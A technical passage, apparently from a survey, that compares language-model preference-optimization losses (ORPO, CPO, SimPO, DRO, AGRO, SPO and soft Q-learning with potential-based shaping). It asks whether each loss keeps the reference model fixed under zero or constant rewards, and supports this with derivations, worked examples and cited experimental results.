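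### The effect of a supervised term

CPO and ORPO contain the same kind of supervised term as SLiC-HF. When the labels are random, this term trains the model to imitate the whole dataset. If A, B and C are equally common in the dataset, ORPO's first expected update to their logits is −0.194, +0.040 and +0.154 at $\lambda=0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. The supervised term accounts for about 86% of the change to logit A, compared with more than 99% for CPO at $\beta=0.1$.

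If the reference model generated the responses, the supervised term instead pulls the policy back toward the reference model. The table shows where training with each loss would settle if the preference labels were assigned by coin toss. The last column assumes pairs of independent samples, including pairs of identical responses.

| Loss | A, B and C equally common in the data | Data sampled from the reference model |
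|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| SimPO | Equal thirds | Equal thirds |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | Equal thirds | 0.48, 0.31, 0.21 |
| CPO, $\beta=0.1$ | Equal thirds | 0.499, 0.300, 0.201 |

ORPO and CPO therefore anchor the model to the training data instead of a reference model. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise describes ORPO's supervised term as a restraint on moving too far from the dataset's distribution.

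Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that ORPO works better when supervised fine-tuning is a separate, earlier stage and the preference stage uses only the odds-ratio term. That change also removes the anchor. With random labels, the remaining term moves the policy toward a probability of one third for each response on either dataset.

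### SimPO and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Replacing the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with an entropy bonus gives a loss close to SimPO's. In their study of DPO's reference policies, Liu and colleagues proved this for the version of the loss without length normalization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) uses the result to give SimPO a theoretical basis.

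The derivation starts from the expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, which has the optimum

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ cancels, as in DPO, and maximizing the probability of the labels gives CPO's first term, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. If every reward is zero, $\pi^*$ is uniform, which matches the equal thirds above.

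The derivation does not produce the length normalization or the target margin. Çağatan and Akgün say plainly that both are practical additions. Length normalization does have a near-justification. If the objective divides each response's entropy term by its length, the optimum satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+1\big)+c(x).$$

SimPO leaves out the $+1$, which makes little difference for long responses. With $\alpha=2$ and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, leaving it out changes the difference in rewards by 0.01. SimPO's target margin is not derived in this way.

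Length normalization and the margin account for much of SimPO's performance. In Meng and colleagues' tests on the fine-tuned Mistral model, removing length normalization lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1, and led to long, repetitive responses. Setting the margin to zero lowered the score to 16.8. The plain loss that Liu and colleagues tested also made responses much longer, and it worked best at a beta of 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO.

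### Maximum-entropy training on the policy's own samples

SimPO trains on a fixed dataset. Çağatan and Akgün asked whether the objective behind it also works when the policy generates its own training responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using RLOO and a learned reward model $r_\phi$. They compared two rewards, where $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$:

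$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\rho(y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The first contains the usual KL penalty, with $\beta=0.05$, and the second contains a length-normalized entropy bonus, with six values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged how often each model's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries. The main danger was overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the summaries get worse.

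| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷, with a better win rate than the starting model |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸, with no gain over the starting model |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

At the lower learning rate, runs of the 1B model with an entropy coefficient of zero did about as well, so the entropy bonus does not explain the model's success there. The bonus shrank in stable runs and grew in overoptimized ones.

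With a well-tuned KL penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model rose at first and then grew slowly. With the entropy bonus, it grew roughly linearly in the 1B and 6.9B models, which did not collapse immediately. The 2.8B model overoptimized severely at similar KL values, so a single KL limit would not have worked for every model size.

Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL divergence between successive policies. It stayed bounded with the KL penalty but kept growing with the entropy bonus, even at much lower learning rates. For the 2.8B model, tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stop the growth. Their explanation is that the KL penalty gets stronger as the policy moves away from the reference model, whereas the entropy bonus rewards responses more as they become less likely. The entropy bonus pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution instead of the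 reference model.

Reversing the sign of the entropy term made training reward low entropy. The 1B model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and its win rate at 0.05 was competitive with the KL-penalized run's. No coefficient gave a stable improvement in the 2.8B model.

The study used only one random seed per configuration, so chance could explain why the middle-sized model did worst. The two penalties also differed in strength. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum length, even the largest entropy coefficient gives the log-probability a weight of about 0.009, less than a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05. A stronger entropy bonus might not have helped, since it would push the model further toward uniformly random text, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference model. The evidence is fairly strong that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute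 for a KL penalty on this task, but the study did not test other tasks.

### Why SimPO can work without an anchor

SimPO has often done well on fixed datasets. In Meng and colleagues' four main setups, which used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points. KL divergence from the starting model also stayed reasonably low, although they measured it only on held-out chosen responses, which could miss drift elsewhere. They attribute the low divergence to small learning rates, varied preference data and language models' general resistance to forgetting. Their runs were also short, with one pass through the data at learning rates between 3×10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that, in principle, a model could reach a low SimPO loss while its text degenerates.

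Çağatan and Akgün's offline experiments are evidence that the learning rate matters. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO, SimPO overoptimized the 1B Pythia model at every target margin they tried, and larger margins made the overoptimization worse. At 2×10⁻⁷, SimPO performed well. A small learning rate limits how far the policy moves in a short run, but it does not change where the policy would eventually end up under the same loss.

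Later comparisons found a smaller advantage. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 19.7 to DPO's 19.2 with Llama 3, and 16.8 to DPO's 17.2 with Qwen3. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method's beta and learning rate and found that the alternatives matched DPO or did worse.

Training without a reference model saves memory. *SimPO* reports about 10% less peak memory per GPU and 20% less run time than a standard DPO implementation for an 8-billion-parameter model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, but warns that SimPO can be less stable in aggressive training. DPO's reference model and dataset are fixed, however, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training,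 and then unload the model. Meng and colleagues note that this would make DPO as memory-efficient as SimPO.

### Retained abilities

If a reference model protected earlier abilities, DPO should preserve them better than SimPO, which has no reference model. Meng and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The "Base" models in the table had been fine-tuned only on chat data before preference training, and the "Instruct" models were off-the-shelf instruction-tuned models.

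| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28.13 | 21.76 | 22.21 | 33.06 | 42.15 |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.49 | 40.33 | 35.25 | 38.74 | 36.85 |
| Llama 3 Base | 46.32 | 38.67 | 31.54 | 46.93 | 50.04 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.69 | 49.81 | 50.72 | 67.40 | 64.59 |

SimPO lost more math ability than DPO in two cases and slightly less in the other two. IPO, which also uses a reference model, fell to 22.67 on Llama 3 Base, below SimPO. CPO and ORPO kept much more math ability in three of the four cases, so the supervised term seems to matter more here than the reference model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DPO and SimPO stayed within two points of the starting score.

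Adding a supervised term to SimPO had a similar benefit. In a later version of the Llama 3 Instruct experiment, which used better preference labels, the supervised term raised the GSM8K score from 55.65 to 64.06 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4.

The learning rate had an even larger effect. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 Instruct with SimPO at three rates and tested it without worked examples in the prompt.

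| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4×10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that SimPO needs stricter training conditions than DPO to prevent forgetting. The SimPO runs show how sensitive the method can be, but without DPO runs at the same learning rates, they cannot show whether a reference model would have prevented the forgetting. With Gemma 2 9B, raising SimPO's learning rate from 6×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ made little difference, and GSM8K scores stayed between 87.4 and 88.3, compared with 87.4 before training and 88.5 after DPO.

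## Fitting log-probability ratios to rewards

DPO needs pairs of responses so that $Z(x)$ cancels. In many datasets, each response instead has its own score, such as a user's thumbs-up or the result of a unit test. DRO, CoPG, AGRO and SPO fit the policy's log-ratios to these scores, and each handles $Z(x)$ differently. A constant reward changes only $Z(x)$, so how a method handles $Z(x)$ determines whether the reference model stays a fixed point.

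Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of response $y$. Rearranging DPO's formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\rho^*(y)=\beta\log Z(x)=V^*(x).$$

The left side is the response's penalized reward, $R_\beta(y)$. The right side depends only on the prompt, so at the optimum every response to a prompt has the same penalized reward. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for A, the optimal probabilities were 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108. A's penalized reward is $1-0.380=0.620$, and for B and C it is $0+0.620=0.620$.

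Tang, Cohen and colleagues call this property generation consistency in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). The property holds for each response separately, so training with a squared error can enforce it on responses from any source, including old policies and human writers. The paper proves that the optimum is the only minimum of this error if the data source can produce the same responses as the reference model.

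### Four losses

DRO (direct reward optimization) comes from Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. It needs only one response per prompt. A second network, $V(x)$, learns the constant while the policy learns the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R_\beta(y)-V(x))^2\big],$$

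where $\mu$ is the source of the data.

CoPG (contrastive policy gradient), which Flet-Berliac and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CoPG}}=\big(R_\beta(y_1)-R_\beta(y_2)\big)^2.$$

Up to scale, IPO is the same loss with the chosen response always earning 0.5 more than the rejected one.

AGRO (any-generation reward optimization), from Tang and colleagues, uses several responses per prompt and minimizes the variance of their penalized rewards:

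$$\mathcal L_{\text{AGRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R_\beta(y)\big].$$

In its gradient, each response's weight is its penalized reward minus the mean penalized reward of the other responses. With two responses, this equals CoPG's gradient up to a constant factor.

SPO (soft policy optimization), from Cohen and colleagues, estimates the constant before training and then leaves it alone. In its squared-error form, the loss is

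$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPO}}=\big(\hat V(x)+\beta\rho(y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The reward is 0 for a correct program and −1 for a failure. For each prompt, the reference model writes 800 responses. If a fraction $S$ of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\big(S+(1-S)e^{-1/\beta}\big).$$

The loss treats each token's share of $\beta\rho(y)$ as that token's advantage. These advantages all start at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model.

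### Zero and constant rewards

When the policy equals the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so a response's penalized reward equals its reward. The table shows the first update on arbitrary data.

| Method | Source of the constant | Zero reward | Constant reward $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Value network | Zero only if $V(x)=0$ | Zero only if $V(x)=c$ |
| CoPG | The other response | Zero | Zero |
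| AGRO | Average of the other responses | Zero | Zero |
| SPO, squared loss | 800 samples per prompt | Zero | Zero |

For CoPG and AGRO, the update is zero in every batch. The table's entry for AGRO is for the loss above, which treats the data source as fixed. Tang and colleagues also derive an on-policy version that accounts for how changes to the policy affect which responses it samples. Its final formula weights each response's gradient by $\tfrac12(R_\beta-\bar R_\beta-\beta)^2$, where $\bar R_\beta$ is the average $R_\beta$ of the other responses. With zero reward, this weight is $\beta^2/2$ at the reference model. The resulting update averages to zero over the policy's own samples but is noisy. Subtracting $\beta^2/2$ from the weight would remove this noise.

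DRO's result depends on how its value network starts. Richemond and colleagues divide the policy gradient by beta, so with a constant reward the first expected update is

$$(c-V(x))\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the supervised fine-tuning update on the dataset, multiplied by the value network's error. Suppose A, B and C are equally common in the data, every reward is 1, and the network starts at 0. The first update is the same as in the earlier supervised example and moves the model toward the data. If every reward is instead 0 and the network starts at 0.5, the logits of A, B and C change by +0.083, −0.017 and −0.067, which moves the model away from the data. Both updates average to zero on samples from the reference model.

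The network's error shrinks as it learns. If each step removes a tenth of the error, the pushes add up to roughly ten times the first one. The policy should eventually return to the reference model, since the loss has its only minimum there, with $V=c$. If the network never learned, the policy would settle somewhere else. With rewards of 1, $V$ fixed at 0 and beta at 0.1, the loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.348, 0.332 and 0.320, close to the data's equal thirds. With rewards of 0 and $V$ fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when A has more than 99.99% of the probability.

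A developer can make DRO pass the zero-reward test by initializing the value network's last layer to zero. Subtracting the dataset's average reward, as Richemond and colleagues did, removes a constant shared by all prompts but leaves any differences in the constant between prompts.

Their experiments suggest that these differences matter. They fine-tuned T5 models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, and had PaLM 2 compare the fine-tuned models' responses with the starting model's. In short runs of a 770-million-parameter model, DRO with separate values won 76.6% of comparisons, and DRO with one value per batch won 72.1%. In full runs, raising only the value network's learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁴ increased the win rate from 76.8% to 79.1%. DRO also won 63.4% of direct comparisons with KTO, which assumes the same $Z$ for every prompt, at this size and 57.5% at 3 billion parameters.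 KTO and DRO differ in other ways, so the comparison between separate values and one value per batch is better evidence that the differences matter.

Testing SPO requires recomputing $\hat V$ under the test reward. If a prompt has no successes among its 800 samples, $\hat V=-1$. Setting all the rewards to zero without recomputing $\hat V$ then leaves an error of 1, and the model learns to imitate whatever data it is trained on.

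The squared loss and the cross-entropy loss also behave differently when the reward is random. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is a fixed function of the response, and set beta to about 0.087 in their main runs. If a coin toss instead decides whether the reward is 0 or −1, the average reward is −0.5, but the formula gives $\hat V\approx-0.06$. The squared loss then pushes the policy away from the data, because the average reward is 0.44 below $\hat V$. Their cross-entropy loss has an expected update of zero, because it fits the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which also determines $\hat V$. The choice of loss could therefore matter when a grader is noisy.

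### Which baselines hold the optimum in place

Developers also apply policy gradients to responses from an older policy. Cao and colleagues ask when the optimum is still a stationary point of such an update. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,(R_\beta(y)-b(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline and $\omega$ is an optional weight on each response.

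At the KL-regularized optimum, every penalized reward equals $V^*(x)$, so the update becomes

$$(V^*(x)-b(x))\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,\nabla\log\pi^*(y\mid x)\big].$$

It is zero if the baseline equals $V^*(x)$. It is also zero if $\omega(y)$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, because this importance weight makes the data count as if it came from the optimal policy. Cao and colleagues prove that these are the only two cases. Without a KL term, rewards still differ between responses at the optimum, so no single baseline can cancel them all, and importance weighting is the only option.

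Importance weights are impractical for long responses because they multiply one ratio per token, so a few responses would dominate every batch. For a 1,000-token response, the weight is about 21,000 if every token's ratio is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99. The remaining option is a KL term with the right baseline. The simplest such baseline is the average penalized reward of the responses to the same prompt, and the resulting update is AGRO's gradient divided by beta.

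With zero reward, the optimum is the reference model and $V^*$ is zero, so the baseline must be zero. With a constant reward $c$, the baseline must be $c$. The group average satisfies both conditions on any data. It also moves a displaced policy back toward the reference model. At the displaced policy from earlier sections (0.6, 0.25 and 0.15), with equally common responses and beta at 0.1, the expected logit changes are −0.0093, +0.0029 and +0.0064.

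Keeping the optimal policy fixed for every reward is harder than passing the zero-reward test. Suppose the baseline averages the rewards without the KL penalty. If the reward is constant, this omission makes no difference at the reference model. But if response A earns 1 and the others earn 0, with beta at 1 and all responses equally common, the baseline is 0.333 while $V^*$ is 0.620. The update at the optimal policy is then −0.114, +0.049 and +0.065 instead of zero.

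Tang and colleagues show a related failure in a small simulation. They combined a reward gradient computed on data from the reference model with the exact gradient of the KL divergence. This method did not converge to the optimal policy, whereas AGRO did. The running example shows how this can happen. With beta at 1 and a reward of 1 for A, the fixed data pushes A's logit up by 0.25 at every step, however likely A has become. The KL term pulls that logit back down by at most about 0.224, so A's probability approaches 1 instead of the optimal 0.731. With zero reward, only the KL gradient remains, so the method passes the test and also has a restoring force.

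The argument for the group average assumes that the model's tokens determine all of the text. But an agent that calls a search engine may get different results from the same query, so penalized rewards can differ even at the optimum. Cao and colleagues note that the optimum is then generally no longer stationary. With zero reward, the reference model is still a fixed point, because its log-ratios are all zero regardless of what the search engine returns.

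### Shifting the baseline

Since lowering the group-average baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times the supervised gradient, the first expected update with zero reward is $\delta(\mu(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for each logit. A positive $\delta$ moves the policy toward the data, and a negative one moves it away. The policy stops where the KL term balances the shift:

$$\beta\big(\rho(y)-\bar\rho\big)=\delta\left(1-\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right),$$

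where $\bar\rho$ is the average log-ratio over the data. The stopping point depends only on the ratio of $\delta$ to beta. The table gives it for zero reward, beta at 0.1 and equally common responses.

| Shift $\delta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.414 | 0.325 | 0.262 |
| +0.01 | 0.484 | 0.306 | 0.210 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| −0.01 | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.188 |
| −0.1 | 0.938 | 0.038 | 0.024 |

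A baseline that is too high does more damage than one that is too low by the same amount, because imitation stops once the policy matches the data, while moving away from the data has no end point. Without a KL term, any positive shift would take the policy all the way to equal thirds, and any negative shift would push it away indefinitely.

SPO can introduce a positive shift by accident. If the reference model solves a problem once in 800 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that 800 samples contain no success. The estimate is then −1, but the correct value is about −0.58, so the baseline is too low by 0.42, almost five times SPO's beta.

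A deliberate positive shift is a form of pessimism, which means distrusting high estimates where data is scarce. Without it, a rare response's fitted log-ratio can be too high by chance, and the policy may produce that response often. Cao and colleagues prove that minimizing AGRO's loss without a shift gives a near-optimal policy if the data covers the responses of every policy the model could become. With the shift, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose own responses the data covers, which is a much weaker requirement.

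The proof models training as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the least favorable reward model that still fits the data. Under the proof's assumptions, the objective with the added supervised term has the same solution as this game, so the policy gets little credit for responses whose quality is uncertain.

The theory requires only a small shift, $\delta=\frac{m-1}{2m\sqrt n}$ for $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses each, $\delta$ is about 0.0044. At beta 0.1, this would move A's settling point in the running example from 0.500 to 0.492. The reference model is no longer an exact fixed point, but the error shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

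### AGRO on math problems

Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with four responses per question. In runs with fresh samples and beta at 0.001, the basic AGRO loss and RLOO with a KL penalty each improved test performance by about 4% over the starting model. The two should perform alike because their expected gradients point in the same direction on the policy's own samples. The on-policy version of AGRO improved test performance by about 7%. Each of these results averages only two seeds.

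The methods differed more when the reference model supplied all the responses throughout training. Without a KL penalty, performance crashed after repeated passes through the data, which is consistent with the calculation above, where fixed data keeps pushing the policy however far it has moved. With beta at 0.01, AGRO reached a higher peak performance than a policy gradient with a token-level KL penalty, and did better after the same number of passes. When old responses replaced only about half of the fresh ones, the two methods performed similarly. AGRO's correction therefore seems most useful when the data is far from the current policy, though Tang and colleagues warn that it can still be unstable in extreme cases.

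### SPO on programming contests

Cohen and colleagues compared SPO with PPO on programming-contest problems. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 100,000 steps with the same beta for both methods. One SPO run used only responses from recent versions of its own policy. Another took half its data from a fixed set of correct solutions, which came from the reference model, earlier training runs, a 70-billion-parameter model and human programmers.

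Every solution in that collection is correct, so the rewards are all equal. AGRO and CoPG would learn nothing about correctness from this half of the data alone, because they only compare responses with each other. SPO can learn from it because $\hat V$ comes from separate samples that include failures. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, SPO's target makes each correct solution about 100 times as likely.

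PPO had the best success rate on a single attempt, at 8.4%, compared with 6.3% for SPO with the mixed data and 6.0% for SPO with only its own data. Both SPO runs were more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. That chance rose steadily under SPO and fell somewhat under PPO, which had learned to write nearly the same solution every time. SPO also trained about 85% faster because it sent new weights to the machines generating responses once every ten batches, instead of after every batch as PPO did.

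These results show that SPO can train stably on very mixed data, but they do not isolate the effect of its starting point. SPO sampled its training responses at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.8, and PPO used a critic and a different loss. In shorter runs, training improved faster with the squared loss than with the cross-entropy loss used in the main comparison. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the constant $\hat V$ matters, because other researchers had fitted similar sums of log-ratios without it and found that the resulting models performed poorly as policies.

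## Soft Q-learning on a language model's logits

DRO, CoPG and AGRO find the constant for each prompt with a value network or by comparing several responses, while soft Q-learning computes it from the policy's own logits. This avoids a second network and allows rewards on individual tokens, but it makes the loss depend on the overall level of the logits. Pretraining leaves that level arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the token probabilities. The simplest version of soft Q-learning therefore changes the reference model even when every reward is zero. A small correction to the loss prevents this.

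### The soft Bellman equation

Q-learning methods learn the value of each action and derive a policy from those values. For a language model, the action is the next token $a$ after text $s$. Let $s'$ be the text with that token appended. Under a KL penalty, the soft Q-value satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{q(s',a')/\beta}.$$

The second term is the value of the new text when all later choices are optimal. It is zero if $a$ ends the response. The optimal policy is

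$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model chooses between two first tokens with equal probability. After one of them, the response ends with A, B or C from the running example, and A earns a reward of 1. After the other, no response earns a reward. At beta 1, the first branch has a value of $\log 1.859=0.620$ and the second has a value of 0. These are the Q-values of the two first tokens, so the optimal policy chooses them with probabilities 0.650 and 0.350.

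A Q-learning loss squares the difference between the two sides of the equation and averages it over a dataset. Like the log-ratio losses, it can use responses from any source that covers the reference model's responses.

### Reading the logits as Q-values

A language model already has a logit for every possible next token, so a developer can train the logits as Q-values. If the logits stood for $q$ itself, however, generating text would require running both the trained model and the reference model, because the formula for $\pi^*$ contains both. Clavier and colleagues avoid this with a change of variable:

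$$g(s,a)=\frac{q(s,a)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s).$$

The optimal policy is now the softmax of $g$, which means exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum, as language models normally do. Substituting $g$ into the Bellman equation gives

$$\beta g(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+\beta v_g(s'),\qquad v_g(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{g(s,a')}.$$

The value of a text is now beta times its log-partition. Training still needs the reference model, but the finished model can generate text without it.

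### Why pretrained logits fail the test

Pretraining determines the logits for each text only up to an additive constant. In soft Q-learning, the Bellman equation also determines that constant, because the log-partition represents a value.

To apply the zero-reward test, set $r=0$ and start $g$ at the reference model's logits, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$. Since $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)=\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)-v_{\text{ref}}(s)$, the logit cancels. The right side of the equation minus the left is $\beta\big(v_{\text{ref}}(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)$, and the starting loss is

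$$\mathcal L_0=\beta^2\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\big(v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)^2\right].$$

Because $v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})$ counts as zero after the last token, the loss is zero only if the log-partition is zero at every position in the data, and ordinary pretraining gives no reason to expect this.

Suppose each response in the running example is a single token and each logit is the token's log-probability plus 3. The logits of A, B and C are then 2.307, 1.796 and 1.391, and the log-partition is 3. At beta 0.1, the error is −0.3 for every response, so the loss starts at 0.09.

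Subtracting 3 from all three logits would bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. But a gradient descent step on a response lowers only that response's logit, by $2\times0.1\times0.3=0.06$ at step size 1. If the data comes from the reference model, A is the most common response, so its logit falls fastest. The expected changes in the logits are −0.030, −0.018 and −0.012, which make A less likely.

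The table follows the expected updates over a longer run on the same data.

| Step | Remaining offset of A, B and C | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |
| 50 | 1.82, 2.22, 2.46 | 0.376, 0.339, 0.285 |
| 150 | 0.66, 1.22, 1.64 | 0.322, 0.335, 0.343 |
| 500 | 0.02, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.441, 0.301, 0.259 |
| 1,000 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.493, 0.298, 0.208 |

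The loss falls throughout, but the policy becomes almost uniform before eventually returning to the reference model, even though the reward contained no information. If the log-partition started at −3 instead, the errors would have the opposite sign, and A's probability would rise to about 0.67 by step 150.

The result also depends on how often each token appears in the data. If A, B and C were equally common, all three logits would fall by 0.02 in the first step and the policy would not change. In a real network, tokens share parameters, so balanced data would not guarantee this.

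### Shifting the reward

The repair uses a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell on potential-based shaping. They showed that adding a term of the form $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, for any function $\phi$ of the text. (With discounting, $\phi(s')$ is multiplied by the discount factor.) This holds for a language model because the added terms cancel in pairs over a complete response, leaving $-\phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt.

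Clavier and colleagues choose $\phi=-\beta v_{\text{ref}}$, so the shaped reward is

$$r(s,a)-\beta v_{\text{ref}}(s')+\beta v_{\text{ref}}(s).$$

In the equation for $g$, the last term combines with $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to give $\beta\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$. With $\ell$ for the logits of the policy, the equation becomes

$$\beta\big(\ell(s,a)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)=r(s,a)+\beta\big(v_\ell(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s')\big).$$

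If the reward is zero and the policy's logits equal the reference model's, both sides are zero for every token. The gradient is then exactly zero in every batch, wherever the responses came from.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) explains the repair another way, by comparing a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives only the original reward but starts with $\phi$ added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) explains that they also choose actions with the same probabilities if the policy depends only on differences between values. A softmax policy meets this condition.

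Here, shaping is equivalent to starting unshaped training from $\ell_{\text{ref}}-v_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model's log-probabilities. In the running example, these are −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609, and the loss at these values is already zero.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict because the two learners must see the same sequence of samples. Training on a fixed dataset meets this requirement. For a neural network, subtracting the frozen $v_{\text{ref}}$ from the logits inside the unshaped loss gives the same formula as the shaped loss, so the gradients also match.

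The repair for language models works because it matches the shaping potential to the logits that training starts from. Shaping with an arbitrary potential would not correct the starting point. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested shaping in a 25-by-25 grid world, using the optimal values as the potential. Whether the agent could benefit from the shaped rewards depended entirely on its initial Q-values.

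### Why normalizing the logits is not enough

A simpler idea is to subtract the log-partition from the logits, so that the loss always sees log-probabilities. This works if the program subtracts the reference model's frozen log-partition, which is the same repair in another form. Normalizing the policy's current logits at every step is different, because the log-partition is then always zero and can no longer represent a value. The equation reduces to

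$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a).$$

This version passes the zero-reward test but cannot learn correctly from a real reward. If A earns 1 and beta is 1, the equation requires log-ratios of 1, 0 and 0, and the resulting probabilities would add up to 1.859. The optimal policy has log-ratios of 0.380, −0.620 and −0.620, each lower by 0.620 because of the log-partition term, which this version omits.

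A worse problem with longer responses is that if only the last token earns a reward, the loss holds all earlier tokens at their reference probabilities, even when an early token determines whether the response succeeds.

### From single tokens to whole responses

The shaped equation links each token only to the next one, so a reward at the end of a response takes many updates to affect the early tokens. If each combination of text and next token has its own logit, the first update changes only the last token's logit, the second also changes the logit of the token before it, and so on. In a 500-token response, the reward would not affect the first token's logit until the 500th update.

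Clavier and colleagues solve this by adding up the equations, an idea they take from an earlier method called path consistency learning. Write $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$ and $r_t$ for its reward. Replacing each logit with the log-probability plus the log-partition gives

$$\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)=r_t-\beta\rho_t+\beta\big(v_\ell(s_{t+1})-v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\big).$$

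When these equations are added from token $t$ to the end, the intermediate log-partitions cancel. The final loss, ShiQ (short for "shifted Q"), squares the remaining difference at every position:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ShiQ}}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\left(\sum_{k\ge t}(r_k-\beta\rho_k)-\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

Every position now receives the final reward from the first update, and the loss needs no importance weights.

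At the first position, this loss has the same form as DRO's, with $\beta(v_\ell(x)-v_{\text{ref}}(x))$ in place of the value network. At the optimum, this term equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, but each log-partition is computed from a sum over only the vocabulary, so training has to store the result of the larger sum in the logits.

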